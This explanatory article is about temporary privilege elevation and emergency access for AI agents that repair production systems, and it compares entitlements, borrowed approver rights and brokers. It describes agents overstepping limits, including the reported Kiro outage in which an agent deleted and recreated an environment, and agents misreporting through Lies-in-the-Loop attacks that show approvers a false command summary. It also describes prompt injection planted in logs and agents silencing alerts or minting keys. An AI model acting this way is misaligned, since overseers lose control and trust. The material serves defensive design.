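# Just-in-time privilege elevation and break-glass access for AI agents

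## What temporary elevation and emergency access are, and what an AI agent changes

Just-in-time privilege elevation is a way of controlling who can change a computer system. An account has few rights by default, receives more when a task needs them, and loses them when the task or a fixed period ends. Break-glass access is an emergency route to the same rights that skips the normal approval and compensates with alarms, full logging and later review. Both practices were developed for human administrators. Companies now also use AI agents to watch and repair production systems (the ones that serve customers). In these agents, a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. When the requester is an agent instead of a person, some of the conditions that both practices rely on are missing.

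### The terms, for a human administrator

A database administrator at an online retailer can read dashboards and logs without changing anything. With the right account, she can also alter a database's settings, delete a table or give a colleague new permissions. These actions require privileged access, which is the right to change or destroy production systems, data or other accounts' rights.

An administrator whose account carries elevated rights all the time has standing privilege. *What is just-in-time access?* (Badman and Kosinski, 2026), an explainer from IBM, which sells access-management products, describes an administrator who needs a database a few times a month but can reconfigure it at any hour. Anyone who steals her credentials gets the same rights, even when she has no need for them. Standing privilege is still the usual arrangement. CyberArk, another vendor in this market, surveyed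 500 US professionals, and SecurityBrief US reported that 91% of them said at least half of their privileged access was "always-on". Only 1% of organizations had fully adopted the just-in-time model.

Under just-in-time elevation, the administrator works from an account with ordinary rights. When she has to change a setting, she files a request that names the database, the reason and the time she needs. A stored rule, the entitlement, sets who may request which rights, the maximum duration, and who must approve. A grant is her request under that rule, together with the temporary rights it gives once someone approves it. Google Cloud's *Privileged Access Manager overview* also uses the terms "entitlement" and "grant". The grant ends at a preset time, its expiry, or earlier if someone cuts it short, which is called revocation. Badman and Kosinski point out that least privilege covers both how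 much access a person has and how long she has it, and that just-in-time access deals with the duration. Full administrator rights for ten minutes are just-in-time but may still be far too broad.

If the database fails overnight and nobody is awake to approve a request, the administrator can use the break-glass route, named after the pane on a fire alarm, to get elevated rights immediately. The system sends an alert when she does this, logs every command, and removes the elevated rights after a short time. Badman and Kosinski warn that without these measures the route would become a permanent back door. Her actions are reviewed afterwards instead of approved in advance, which works only if somebody reads the log and can ask her to explain what she did.

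### The controls in NIST SP 800-53

US federal agencies and their contractors work from a catalogue of controls published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53). Many of the controls have blanks where each organization fills in its own periods, roles and conditions. The current text is Revision 5, from 2020. The controls below keep their 2020 wording, since none of them is in the list of changes for release 5.2.0, a minor update from August 2025.

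AC-2(2) requires an organization to remove or disable temporary and emergency accounts automatically, after a period it sets for each type. NIST wants this to happen on a consistent schedule rather than at the administrator's convenience. STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5* lists the control in the baselines for moderate- and high-impact systems. An organization creates temporary accounts through its normal procedure, but it creates emergency accounts in response to a crisis and may bypass normal authorization to do so.

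NIST distinguishes temporary and emergency accounts from "accounts of last resort", such as a local login for when the network is down, which stay available and have no automatic end date. A break-glass administrator account whose credentials are sealed in a safe for years looks much more like an account of last resort than an emergency account. AC-2(2) would then not require it to be disabled automatically after use, so whoever builds the break-glass route has to arrange another way to disable it.

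AC-2(2) also differs from current practice in that it covers whole accounts, while just-in-time elevation often leaves the account in place and changes its rights. AC-2(6), on dynamic privilege management, is closer. It covers systems in which identities stay fairly constant and privileges change with operational need. One of its examples is revoking a user's privileges immediately instead of waiting for a new session.

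AC-3(2), dual authorization, requires two authorized people to approve certain privileged commands, chosen by the organization, before they can run. NIST aims this control at insider threats and suggests rotating approvers to reduce the risk of collusion. It also tells organizations to consider the risk of requiring two approvals when public or environmental safety needs an immediate response.

AC-3(10), "audited override", covers emergencies. An organization may let people in roles it has defined override automated access controls under conditions it has defined, and the override leaves an audit record. NIST's examples are a threat to human life and an event that threatens critical missions or business functions. Older guidance, reproduced in Open Security Architecture's *AC-03 Access Enforcement*, only recommended that organizations consider a "controlled, audited, and manual override"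 for emergencies. Revision 4 made the override a control and had organizations define the conditions for it but not the roles, as the copy in CSF Tools' *AC-3* shows. Revision 5 added the roles, so an organization that adopts the control must now decide who may override access controls as well as when.

None of these controls mentions AI agents, but the catalogue covers them because NIST counts "processes acting on behalf of users" among the subjects whose access a system must control. Dual authorization, however, calls for two individuals, and NIST describes privileged roles as roles that organizations assign to individuals. On a literal reading, an agent can request access but cannot be one of the two approvers, and it probably cannot hold the override role either. This reading is weak guidance, since the wording is from 2020 and its drafters were presumably not trying to settle what an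 agent may do.

### An incident at 02:10

Suppose the retailer's checkout service starts failing at night and customers cannot pay. An AI agent monitors the production systems under an agent identity, which is the agent's own account rather than a login borrowed from a person. The account can read logs, measurements and configuration but cannot change anything.

At 02:10 the agent finds in the logs that one database is refusing new connections. It then checks the configuration and finds that the database's connection limit is too low for the night's traffic. To fix this, a person or a system has to raise that limit, which this database applies without a restart, and then restart the checkout service so that it reconnects. Both steps need privileged access.

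With standing privilege, the agent could carry out the repair immediately, but on any other night it could use the same account to restart the wrong service or delete the database. *1Password's research finds AI agent adoption is outpacing governance* (Atwell, 2026) reports that 40% of developers give agents access that nobody revokes when the task is done. 1Password, which sells tools for managing such access, surveyed 1,000 US employees online in May and June 2026, half of them developers. The figure is a share of developers, not of agents, and some of the access may have been read-only, but it is a rough sign that standing access for agents is common.

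### What is different when an agent asks

A human administrator who wanted the same two rights would first log in with a password and then a second factor, such as a code or a tap on her phone. The second factor is meant to show that a particular person is present and wants this session now. An agent has no phone, so non-human accounts usually present a signed token or a certificate instead, as Badman and Kosinski describe. The token identifies the software that sent the request, but it is just as valid when that software is following an attacker's instructions. An engineer could store the secret that generates the phone codes where the agent can read it, and the agent would then pass the check, but the second factor would have become another stored password.

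An agent's speed affects both how it requests access and how it uses it. A person can often wait for a human approver, but a service account that makes thousands of requests a day cannot, so, according to Badman and Kosinski, systems approve its requests automatically by policy. An agent can likewise produce more requests than anyone can read with care, and it can send a reworded one seconds after a refusal. A time limit also restrains an agent less than a person, because software can run many more commands in thirty minutes than someone who has to type each one, read the result and think about the next. Detection often takes much longer than that. Delinea (2026), also a vendor, surveyed 2,254 IT and security leaders and found that 55% of organizations took a full day or longer to notice that an AI agent had stepped outside its scope. A grant to an agent therefore has to be narrow in what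 it permits, because a short expiry alone leaves time for a lot of damage.

An agent's stated reason for a request also differs from a person's. When the administrator writes that the database has run out of connections, she is reporting what she saw, under her own name. The agent's reason is generated text, and anything the agent has read can shape it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, describes how an outsider can plant instructions in content that a tool returns to the agent, such as an email, a web page or a support ticket. This attack is called indirect prompt injection. The retailer's agent reads checkout logs, which can contain whatever a customer typed into the address field. An attacker could write there that the standard remedy for this error is full administrator rights on the payments database.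 The agent could then request those rights with a fluent, plausible reason, and an approver who read only that reason would have no cause to refuse.

People also fall for planted text, as in phishing, but an agent has to read untrusted material to do its job. In Atwell's survey, 47% of developers said an agent of theirs had taken an unintended action after following instructions in untrusted content. One such episode was enough for a yes, so the figure doesn't measure how often this happens. Surapani and colleagues assume that language models are unreliable, but not that they are malicious, and conclude that a model's output should inform the authorization decision but never be the decision. At 02:10, that means comparing the agent's account with evidence the agent did not write, such as the database's own count of open connections.

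The last difference is that break-glass access for people relies partly on the threat of discipline. An administrator who uses it without good reason has to face her manager and may lose her job. NIST also has organizations align account management with their procedures for staff who leave or transfer. An agent has no job to lose, and although its operators can stop it by disabling its account, nobody should count on that threat to make it careful.

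A person has to be responsible for what an agent does, but firms do not agree on who. When 1Password asked who is held accountable in practice for an agent's actions, 24% of respondents named the leadership of the team or department, 19% the person using the agent, 17% the company's leadership, 13% the security team and 5% the agent itself. Only 36% of the IT leaders in Delinea's survey could always trace sensitive access by an AI system back to a named human who had authorized it. An agent's entitlement needs a named human owner before the first request, because responsibility is much harder to settle after an outage. The disagreement over responsibility is also one reason people dispute whether an agent should ever activate emergency access itself.

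Some of these differences also apply to service accounts, the accounts under which ordinary programs run. They too have no phone, act at machine speed, and face no discipline. But as Surapani and colleagues note, a conventional service account runs a stable program against resources fixed in advance. An engineer can therefore read the code and learn what it will request. An agent chooses its operations as it runs, partly based on text it has just read. Of the differences above, existing practice for service accounts is worst at handling requests that such text can shape.

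### How an agent gets an identity before it has any rights

An agent needs a credential to prove its identity before it can request rights, but just-in-time elevation is meant to issue credentials only after a request. Surapani and colleagues call this the bootstrap paradox. For a new employee, a colleague resolves it by checking her papers and setting up her login on her first day. For software, the tempting shortcut is to put a long-lived key in the agent's configuration. Anyone who holds that key can use it, and if it also permits changes, it is a form of standing privilege.

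Their solution is to keep two things apart. The bootstrap identity authenticates the running software and does nothing else. In a cloud environment the platform that runs the agent can vouch for it with a short-lived credential, so no permanent secret has to sit in a file. The authority to act comes separately, and only once the agent has proposed a specific call. Before issuing it, the system checks

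- whether a valid chain of delegation leads back to whoever gave the agent its task,
- whether the operation lies within the scope of that task,
- whether the arguments satisfy policy (a new limit of 500 might, one of 500,000 might not),
- whether the time and session allow the action,
- whether there is enough evidence of where the request came from.

Someone who steals the bootstrap credential can pose as the agent and file requests, but cannot use the credential to change the database.

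The scheme is a design principle drawn from a literature review, and parts of it remain unresolved. Vouching for an agent is harder outside infrastructure that the organization controls. No widely adopted vocabulary exists for expressing the purpose a human approved, either. For example, a database can enforce permission to change a setting, but it has no standard way to restrict that permission to ending tonight's checkout failure.

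These gaps do not yet affect many organizations, because their agents start out with somebody else's identity. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026), a Cloud Security Alliance survey sponsored by the access-management vendor Aembit, found that 36% of organizations give agents a dedicated identity, 43% use shared service accounts, and 31% let agents run under a human user's identity (respondents could pick several answers). An agent that uses an existing account starts with all of that account's permissions, which leaves nothing to elevate. It also makes the logs less clear, and only 32% of organizations could very clearly tell an agent's actions from a person's.

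The retailer's agent has its own identity, with permission to read and to file requests. At 02:10 it needs two more rights, one to change a single setting on a single database and the other to restart a single service.

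## Deciding what an agent may request and whose rights are raised

An administrator has to write the entitlement before the agent can request anything, so when the agent makes a request at 02:10, the decision about what it may ask for is already weeks or months old. The administrator sets the most access that any request under the entitlement can grant. She also decides whose rights are raised on approval: the agent's own, the approver's, or neither, if a broker makes the change. A broker is a service that holds the privileged credential and carries out approved actions, so that the agent never holds the credential.

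### The fields of an entitlement

Google Cloud's Privileged Access Manager is a convenient example because it accepts agent identities as requesters and Google documents each field. According to Google Cloud's *Create entitlements in Privileged Access Manager*, an administrator first chooses whether the entitlement applies to a whole organization, a folder within it, or a single project (a container for related resources). Roles given at a higher level also apply to everything below it, so an entitlement for one database belongs on the project that contains the database.

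She then lists the requesters, up to 20 accounts or groups. If she lists a group, every member can file a request, although only the member who files it receives the rights. Listing the individual agent's identity is safer because teams often add new agents. If she listed a group called "automation", an agent that joined it next month could request production access without anyone editing the entitlement.

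The entitlement then lists up to 30 roles. A role is a set of permissions, and an administrator can create a custom role with only the permissions a task needs. Google warns against including service agent roles, which are meant for Google's own services. Some of them contain very powerful permissions, and Google can change the permissions in these roles without notice, so an entitlement that includes one could grant more access without anyone at the retailer changing it.

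Each role can carry a condition, an expression that must be true for the role to apply. Google's sample condition limits a role to the hours from 08:00 on. A condition can also refer to the resource by its service, type or name. Google Cloud notes that not every service recognizes these resource conditions. Its *Attribute reference for IAM Conditions* lists Cloud SQL (Google's managed databases), Compute Engine and Kubernetes Engine among the services that recognize a condition on the service. Such a condition can confine a role to databases in general, but confining it to one database takes a condition on the resource's name. A builder should test that condition by attempting the same change on a different database and checking that it fails.

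An entitlement's maximum grant duration can be set from 30 minutes to 168 hours (one week). Google Cloud's *Package google.cloud.privilegedaccessmanager.v1*, the reference for programmers, adds that a requester may ask for less than the maximum but not more. A company that wants 20-minute grants can't set that limit in the entitlement. The program that runs the agent has to set each request to 20 minutes, using code that the language model cannot alter, and approvers have to refuse anything longer.

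The administrator can make the free-text justification required or optional. Google's server does not validate the text. An agent can always fill in this field, so requiring it gives reviewers something to read later but does not filter out any requests.

Last, the administrator names the approvers and sets how many of them must agree. In a preview feature, customers on the higher tiers of Google's Security Command Center can require two rounds of approval, with up to five approvals in each. She can also require no approval. Google Cloud suggests something like this for automated tasks, where an agent identity would "self-elevate" instead of holding a role permanently. This protects better than standing privilege against someone who steals the agent's credential and doesn't know about the elevation system. It does little against planted instructions, because an agent that follows them can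 raise its own rights at any time. Google's API also doesn't support adding an approval step to an entitlement created without one, so the administrator would have to write a new entitlement and delete the old one.

### Narrowing a request to named resources

A requester can ask for less than the entitlement allows. According to Google Cloud's *Request temporary elevated access with Privileged Access Manager*, the requester attaches a file that selects roles from the entitlement and lists, for each role, the exact names or name prefixes of the resources it should cover. Google turns the list into a condition on the temporary role. This feature is also in preview, for customers on the same two tiers of Security Command Center.

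The generated condition in Google's sample response requires a resource to be a particular storage bucket and also to have a name that starts with the prefix for virtual machines. No resource can satisfy both requirements, so a grant with this condition would permit nothing. This may be only an error in the documentation, but the retailer should check the generated condition in a rehearsal, before it needs the grant in an outage.

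Narrowing a request helps limit the mistakes of an honest agent. An agent that requests rights over only the checkout database cannot damage the stock database by confusing the two names. But a hijacked agent has no reason to narrow its request. Google says administrators can force requesters to customize the scope, but the requester still chooses which scope to request. Administrators should therefore write each entitlement assuming that the agent will one day request everything in it and give a plausible justification.

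### The entitlement for the checkout repair

An entitlement for the two rights that the agent needs at 02:10 could look as follows.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Name | checkout-connection-repair |
| Where it applies | The project that contains the checkout systems |
| Requester | The monitoring agent's own identity, no groups |
| Role for the database | A custom role that can edit database settings, on condition that the resource is the checkout database |
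| Role for the service | A custom role that can restart a service, on condition that the resource is the checkout service |
| Maximum duration | 30 minutes, the lowest value Google allows; each request asks for 20 |
| Justification | Required from the requester and from the approver |
| Approval | One person from the group of on-call engineers |
| Notifications | The agent's human owner |

The service role should allow a restart and nothing else, because permission to deploy a new version would let the agent run code of its choice on a system that handles payments.

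The database role is harder to limit. The agent needs to change only one number, but a cloud provider may offer a single permission for editing all of a database's settings, which can include the backup schedule. A condition can't restrict the agent to one setting because it can name the database but not the setting. The administrator has to accept the wider role or put something between the agent and the database that can distinguish between settings.

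### A temporary role for the agent's own identity

The entitlement above uses the simplest of the three designs, which temporarily gives the agent's own account more rights. After the agent files a request and an engineer approves it, Privileged Access Manager adds an entry to the project's access policy, the list of who holds which role. The entry gives the agent identity the two roles, subject to the entitlement's conditions and a time limit. The agent makes its changes with the same credential it uses to read logs. When the time is up, Privileged Access Manager removes the entry.

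The rights are as narrow as the roles and conditions allow. The logs are also fairly clear, since the account that changes the database belongs to the agent and no person uses it. Google's record of the grant lists the requester, the approver, and when access began and ended. To find out which approval allowed a particular change, a reviewer has to match that record with the database's log by account and time. Google deletes a grant from Privileged Access Manager 30 days after it ends, leaving the reviewer with only the audit logs.

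If an attacker hijacks the agent during the grant, they can use every permission in both roles on the two named resources until the grant ends. They could set the connection limit to one, or restart checkout every few seconds. The engineer approved these roles for a stated purpose, but Google can enforce only the roles. The attacker could not reach the stock database or the customer records in another project, so the incident would be much smaller than if the agent had standing administrator rights.

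### The approver's rights on loan to the agent

Microsoft uses on-behalf-of access in Azure SRE Agent, a product that monitors and repairs systems in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The agent here borrows the rights of the person who approves. In Microsoft's *Agent Permissions*, the agent has an identity of its own, and whoever sets it up chooses between two levels. "Privileged" lets the agent take approved actions directly with its own rights, which is standing privilege with a confirmation step. "Reader" is meant for diagnosis. At 02:10, an agent at the Reader level would go through these steps:

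1. It tries to raise the connection limit with its own identity, and Azure refuses.
2. It shows a prompt which explains that the command failed and offers to run it again with the user's credentials, within a stated scope.
3. A person with the product's administrator role clicks "Grant permissions". Ordinary users cannot do this, and neither can anyone with a personal Microsoft account.
4. The agent receives a token that carries the administrator's authority, and repeats the command with it.
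5. Microsoft stores the token, encrypted, with the record of the approval.

In a "deep investigation", a longer task with many operations, the agent reuses the token for every operation but doesn't carry it over to other tasks or sessions. An administrator who reads and approves one command may therefore have authorized a series of others that she was never shown. The reuse is easy to miss, because *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent*, a second Microsoft page about the same product, leaves it out and explains only that the agent returns to its own identity "after the operation completes".

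How narrow the agent's rights are depends mostly on who approves the request. The people who can approve a change at 02:10 are usually senior and hold broad rights, so the agent gets more rights from them than it would from a junior colleague. The scope stated in the prompt limits the token somewhat, but Microsoft does not explain how strictly. A company using this design can reduce the danger by giving its approvers separate accounts with only the rights they might need to lend.

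It is also uncertain whose name appears in the log, and Microsoft's description of the permission flow does not make this clear. The command runs with the administrator's credentials, so the database may well record her as the person who made the change. A builder should run a harmless command this way and check what Azure records. If only the administrator's name appears, a reviewer will need the stored approval record to tell her own work from the agent's.

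A hijacked agent could do whatever the token allows for as long as the investigation lasts. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, in which an intermediary uses its authority for somebody who is not entitled to it. Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a variant, in which an agent uses a human user's authority to follow untrusted content. They also expect authority to shrink as it passes from a person to an agent and on to a tool, but in on-behalf-of access it may hardly shrink.

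Press reports about Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, describe inherited rights of this kind. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* relays a Financial Times account of a 13-hour outage in December 2025. Engineers had let Kiro make changes, and it chose to delete and recreate an environment. Kiro reportedly had its operator's permissions and needed no second approval. Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically a misconfigured role, that only one service in one region went down, and that any tool or manual action could have done the same. It has since made peer review mandatory for production access. Fortune (2026) reports the same disagreement. The point that matters for choosing a design is that both sides accept the access was too broad.

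Azure's Reader level also includes more than read access. Microsoft always assigns the agent a role called Monitoring Contributor across the whole subscription, the unit in which Azure groups and bills a customer's resources. This role lets the agent close alerts and update monitoring settings, so an agent that reads planted text could silence alerts about its own behavior without asking anyone. The retailer's agent, by contrast, cannot change anything until someone approves a grant, and anyone building a similar system should check that theirs has the same restriction.

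### A broker that acts for the agent

In the remaining design, the agent asks the broker to perform a named action, such as "set the connection limit of the checkout database to 500". The broker checks that a valid grant covers the action and that the value is within the permitted range. It then performs the action with its own credential and returns the result, so the agent never accesses the database directly and the approver's token is not used to access it.

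Ping Identity's *What is Agent Privilege?* (2026) describes a commercial product that works partly like this. The product is a gateway in front of servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard through which agents call tools. The gateway inserts the credential into the agent's call, enforces time limits, and applies policy to each tool. Requests from agents follow the same approval steps as requests from people. However, the product is for personal agents, such as coding assistants on an employee's laptop, which act for that employee and have no credential of their own. It would need some adaptation for an agent that works alone at night. The page is a vendor's description and contains no test results.

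A broker can grant narrower rights than cloud roles can, because its builder decides which actions exist. The retailer's broker could offer one action that sets the connection limit to a value between 300 and 800, and another that restarts the checkout service. This would solve the problem with the database role, since no action would change the backup schedule. This works only if the actions are specific. If the broker accepts any database command and adds the password, a hijacked agent can do nearly as much as it could with the password in hand.

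The database logs every change under the broker's account, whichever agent asked for it, so the broker has to keep its own log of who requested and who approved each action. Ping Identity advertises such a log, which separates a person's actions from those an agent took for that person. Attaching the grant's identifier to each command also helps a reviewer match the two logs without guessing from timestamps.

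The weakness of this design is that the broker always holds privileged credentials for every system it serves, so an attacker who takes it over gets more than he would from any single agent. Moving the standing privilege from the agent to the broker is still a good trade if the broker is a small, conventional program that does not run a language model or treat log entries or web pages as instructions, because engineers can review it line by line. However, somebody has to build and maintain the broker, and if it fails at 02:10, the agent cannot make the repair.

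For the retailer, I would be misleading to call any of these designs safest in every case.

The choice depends on how narrow the cloud provider's permissions are. A temporary role is enough for the restart because one permission covers just that action. A broker is worth the effort for the database setting if the only available permission covers every setting. On-behalf-of access takes the least preparation but gives the company the least control over what access the agent receives.

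### Rights that no agent should be able to request

Some rights should not appear in any entitlement for an agent, whichever design the company uses and however many people would have to approve.

- **Creating credentials.** Suppose the agent creates a new key for a privileged service account five minutes into a grant. When the grant ends, Privileged Access Manager removes the agent's temporary role, but the key belongs to another account and keeps working.
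- **Editing access policy.** An agent with this right can give itself, or any other account, a permanent role. It can also alter the very entry that was supposed to expire. Google's system marks a grant when something else has modified its entries, and from then on it has no certainty about what access the account has.
- **Deleting logs or backups.** Without logs nobody can review what the agent did, and without backups a mistake that would have cost an hour may be impossible to undo.
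- **Changing the elevation system.** In Google's system, a change to an entitlement's list of approvers also applies to requests that are already waiting. An agent that could edit the list could add an account it controls and have that account approve its pending request.

Permissions to create credentials and edit access policy are the most dangerous to grant just in time, because an agent can use them to keep access after the time limit expires. For example, an agent with 20 minutes of elevated access could create a key that lasts a year.

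These rights are easy to include by accident. An administrator cannot tell from the name of a broad administrator role that it includes permission to create keys, so they have to read the list of permissions in each role. The rights also overlap. On a Google project, an account needs permission to set the project's access policy to create an entitlement, so anyone who can manage the elevation system can already edit that policy. When a repair requires one of these rights, a person should make it under their own account.

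### Microsoft's block on privileged roles, and a test of it

Microsoft enforces part of such a list in software. Its directory service, Entra, manages an organization's accounts and logins and has a special type of identity for agents. Nobody can assign these identities a custom role, or roles such as Global Administrator, Privileged Role Administrator and User Administrator. Microsoft also blocks certain permissions in Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs manage the directory, so even an administrator cannot consent to them for an agent. Microsoft's reason is that many powerful functions assume a human administrator "with careful intent".

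This block is stronger than a company rule because administrators cannot make exceptions. But Microsoft still permits many roles, including Exchange Administrator, SharePoint Administrator and Microsoft 365 Backup Administrator. Microsoft describes the permitted roles as lower-privileged, but they are so only compared with the ones it blocks.

Compass Security, a security-testing firm, examined the block in May 2026. Its tester tried to assign 1,041 permissions to an agent identity, and Entra refused 97 of them, about 9%. Most of the 944 it allowed may be harmless, but the firm judged six dangerous enough to threaten the whole directory. One of the six lets its holder add credentials to all applications, even though Microsoft blocks a similarly named permission to manage them. Several of the others concern assigning roles. Adding credentials and assigning roles are the two kinds of permission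 that let an agent make temporary access permanent.

The firm also found that the AI Administrator role, which Microsoft allows for agents, could be used to add credentials to agent blueprints. A blueprint is a template that holds the login credentials for all the agent identities created from it. The tests do not show whether an agent with the role could add credentials too, but it would be unwise to give an agent the role. Anyone who steals a blueprint's credentials can log in as any agent under it, which is a reason to give an agent that works on production systems its own blueprint. An agent identity can also inherit permissions through its blueprint, and a reviewer who looks only at the identity will not see them.

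The most important result for an agent that repairs databases is that Compass Security observed no restrictions on the roles that govern resources in Azure itself, and could make an agent identity an Owner. Microsoft's block protects the directory, which would not contain the retailer's database. The research took about two weeks, and Microsoft is still changing the product, so some of the gaps may have closed since. A company should repeat the test with its own list of forbidden rights, and until then assume that only its entitlements keep those rights from an agent.

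### How long a grant should last

The usual argument for short grants is that they reduce the time an agent holds elevated rights. Suppose, for illustration, that the retailer's agent needs six 20-minute grants a week. It then holds elevated rights for 2 of the week's 168 hours, or 1.2% of the time, compared with 100% under standing privilege. If each grant lasted 30 minutes, Google's minimum setting, the total would be 3 hours, or 1.8%. A single grant at Google's maximum of seven days would cover the whole week and would effectively be standing privilege.

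The 1.2% is a fair estimate of the risk from a thief who steals the agent's credential and tries it at a random moment, but it is far too low for a hijacked agent. An attacker who plants text in the checkout logs can prompt the agent to request a grant instead of waiting for one. The agent also reads the most untrusted material while it investigates a fault, which is when someone is likely to approve a request.

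The calculation also leaves out the agent's speed. At 30 writes a minute, the agent can make 600 writes in one 20-minute grant. Cutting the grant to 10 minutes would still allow 300, and the repair needs only two. A cap of four writes would let the agent retry a step or restore the old limit, and would reduce the maximum number of harmful writes from 600 to four.

Google's entitlement has no field for the number of writes, so a broker or the database would have to enforce the cap. Surapani and colleagues list "aggregation bounds", which limit what many individually permitted actions can add up to, among the main unsolved problems in authorizing agents. A cap on the number of writes is a crude bound of this kind, because one write can delete a database. It only works together with a narrow scope, which determines what each of the four writes can do.

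The length of the grant should then depend on how long the work takes. Raising the limit and restarting checkout might take five minutes, and the agent needs perhaps ten more to see whether customers can pay again. A twenty-minute grant leaves time to reverse the change if they cannot. A much shorter grant could expire with the limit raised but the service still down, and the engineer would have to approve a second request for the same repair.

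## Handling a request so that the approval covers the change made

Seconds after 02:10, the agent requests 20 minutes of access to the checkout database and the checkout service. Before the agent can change the connection limit, an engineer has to read the request and Google has to activate the rights. The situation may have changed by then, and the agent may send a different command from the one it described. The retailer therefore has to check that the approval still covers the change when the agent makes it.

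### The states of a request

Google Cloud gives each request a status that the program running the agent can read and act on. The right-hand column lists actions the program could take for each status.

| Status | Meaning | What the agent's program should do |
|---|---|---|
| Approval awaited | No approver has decided yet | Continue the investigation with read access |
| Scheduled | The rights will start at a set time if the approvals are in by then | Wait |
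| Activating | Google is adding the roles | Wait |
| Activation failed | Google could not add the roles, and retrying will not help | Alert a person |
| Active | The agent has the roles | Check that the fault still exists, then make the change |
| Denied | An approver refused | Stop, and do not reword the request |
| Expired | Nobody answered in time | Ask again only if the fault still exists |
| Ended | The grant is over and Google has removed the roles | Report what was done |
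| Revoking, Revoked | Someone is ending or has ended the grant early | Stop and report |
| Withdrawing, Withdrawn | A withdrawal is under way or complete | Stop and report |

Google gives the status "Expired" only to requests that nobody answered, and "Ended" to grants that reach their expiry. A reviewer who searches for expired grants by that status will therefore find only requests that never gave anyone access.

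An unanswered request stays open for 24 hours, and the access period starts at approval, not at the request. Suppose an engineer repairs checkout by hand at 02:40 and forgets the agent's request. A colleague who clears the queue at 09:00 could approve it, giving the agent 20 minutes of write access during business hours with nothing to repair. In one sample record in Google Cloud's *Approve or deny grants with Privileged Access Manager*, someone requests an hour of access at 03:08 for "Emergency service for outage", and an approver agrees at 23:01, almost 20 hours later. In another, the approver denies a request after about a minute and a half because the outage is over. These records are illustrations, but the system allows either outcome.

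The simplest remedy is to make denying open requests part of closing an incident. The agent's program should also check the database's connection count again once the grant is active, and leave the rights unused if the fault has gone. A third option is to schedule the request, since under Google's rule a scheduled request lapses at its start time if nobody has approved it. A request scheduled for 02:20 could no longer be approved at 02:21, but the agent could not start before 02:20 even if the engineer approved it at 02:12. During an outage, that delay could leave customers unable to pay for longer, so scheduling is better suited to planned maintenance.

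Google also limits each requester to ten open grants under an entitlement, and no two of them can have the same scope. An agent therefore can't file a reworded version of a request while the original is pending, although it could do so after a denial.

### What the approver needs to see at 02:10

A request in Google's system does not include the command. It shows the engineer that the agent wants two roles on two resources for 20 minutes, but for anything else about the planned change she has to rely on the agent's own text. The retailer should therefore send her a fuller message, such as the one below (the numbers are invented).

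| Item | What the engineer reads | Where the fact comes from |
|---|---|---|
| First command | Set the connection limit of the checkout database from 300 to 500 | The current value from the database, the new value from the command itself |
| Second command | Restart the checkout service once | The command itself |
| Evidence | 300 of 300 connections in use, new ones refused since 02:06 | The database's own counters |
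| Way to undo it | Set the limit back to 300. Nobody can undo a restart, which interrupts checkout briefly | A procedure written by the service's owners |
| Conditions | The limit is still 300 when the command runs | The database, read again at that moment |
| Time limit | 20 minutes from approval | The request |
| Explanation | The agent's account of the fault, marked as unverified | The agent |

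In a similar example from UT Austin lecture slides, an agent asks to publish a make-up quiz. The request lists the quiz, the student, the opening and closing times, a fingerprint of the questions, and two preconditions (nobody has attempted the quiz, and it is not yet published). According to the slides, "Approve deployment" is too vague a request because the approval has to be tied to the exact effect whose consequences the operator evaluated.

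Microsoft's *Execute Mitigations* includes a sample approval message from Azure SRE Agent. At 3:47 AM, the agent reports that memory on the prod-api service is at 94%, recommends a restart, and offers buttons to approve or deny. As evidence, it gives the time the rise began, the absence of recent deployments, and an earlier incident that a restart resolved. The message tells the engineer the target and the reason, but not the exact command, the effect on customers, or how long the approval lasts. The agent also wrote all the evidence itself, and the past incident comes from the agent's own memory.

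The button's wording also matters in this product. "Approve action" means the agent already has the rights and only needs consent. An engineer working at night who expects that button may click "Grant permissions" without noticing that she has lent the agent her own access.

A hijacked agent can also give a false description of its command in the approval message. *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) discusses an attack called Lies-in-the-Loop, in which a hijacked coding agent displays a harmless summary while a different command runs. Weng's remedy is a separate program that intercepts the real command and describes it to the approver over a channel the agent cannot access. The program then ties the approval to a hash of the command, a short fingerprint that changes if the command changes at all. Weng built the parts that describe commands and check the hash, but only assumed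 that the agent has no other way to run commands and that the channel is safe.

Describing commands was hard. The prototype flagged 90% of 1,330 known ways to abuse ordinary Unix tools and let the other 10% through as harmless. It also marked 87% of 28,798 examples of normal use as impossible to inspect, so an engineer would have to approve nearly everything. Most of this difficulty comes from free-form shell commands. A broker that offers only two named actions largely avoids it, because a request such as "set the limit to 500" needs no decoding.

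### Approving a period of access or a single action

For 20 minutes, a grant in Google's system covers everything the two roles permit. The engineer could instead approve a single action, such as changing the limit from 300 to 500. In Review mode, Azure SRE Agent asks for approval of each write command but runs read commands immediately.

Approving single actions is better when the agent can state the whole change beforehand, as it can at 02:10. The engineer could approve both steps together, in a fixed order, without giving the agent any other rights. This still depends on her reading the command. Microsoft blocks all deletions, as well as every command for its store of secret keys, but its list of write commands includes creating a role assignment. If the agent's own account may assign roles, the engineer could approve permanent access with the same button she uses to approve a restart.

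Approving a period of access suits work in which each step depends on the result of the last. Recovering a damaged table might take forty commands that nobody can list in advance, and an engineer who had to approve each one would soon stop reading them. Before approving a period, she should consider the most harmful command the role allows. If the company could not reverse its effects, a person should do the work. The two kinds of approval also work well together. The grant sets the outer limits, and a broker requires approval for each write within them.

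Approving actions one at a time also has a weakness. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that each action can be allowed while the series does something the user has forbidden. For example, restarting checkout once is a repair, but a fourth restart within ten minutes is close to an outage. The paper proposes showing the approver the combined effect of the pending action and earlier ones. For the retailer, a line in the message listing what the agent has already changed that night would be enough.

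A command's effect can also change after the command is approved. Suppose "checkout database" is an alias, and at 02:14 an automatic failover points it at a standby machine. The command still matches the approved text exactly but would change a database that nobody examined. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* calls this problem stale consent and argues that people should approve effects instead of calls. It proposes a program that does a dry run of a risky action first. A dry run gives the approver better information, but the effect can still change between her approval and the real run.

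### The five parts of a complete justification

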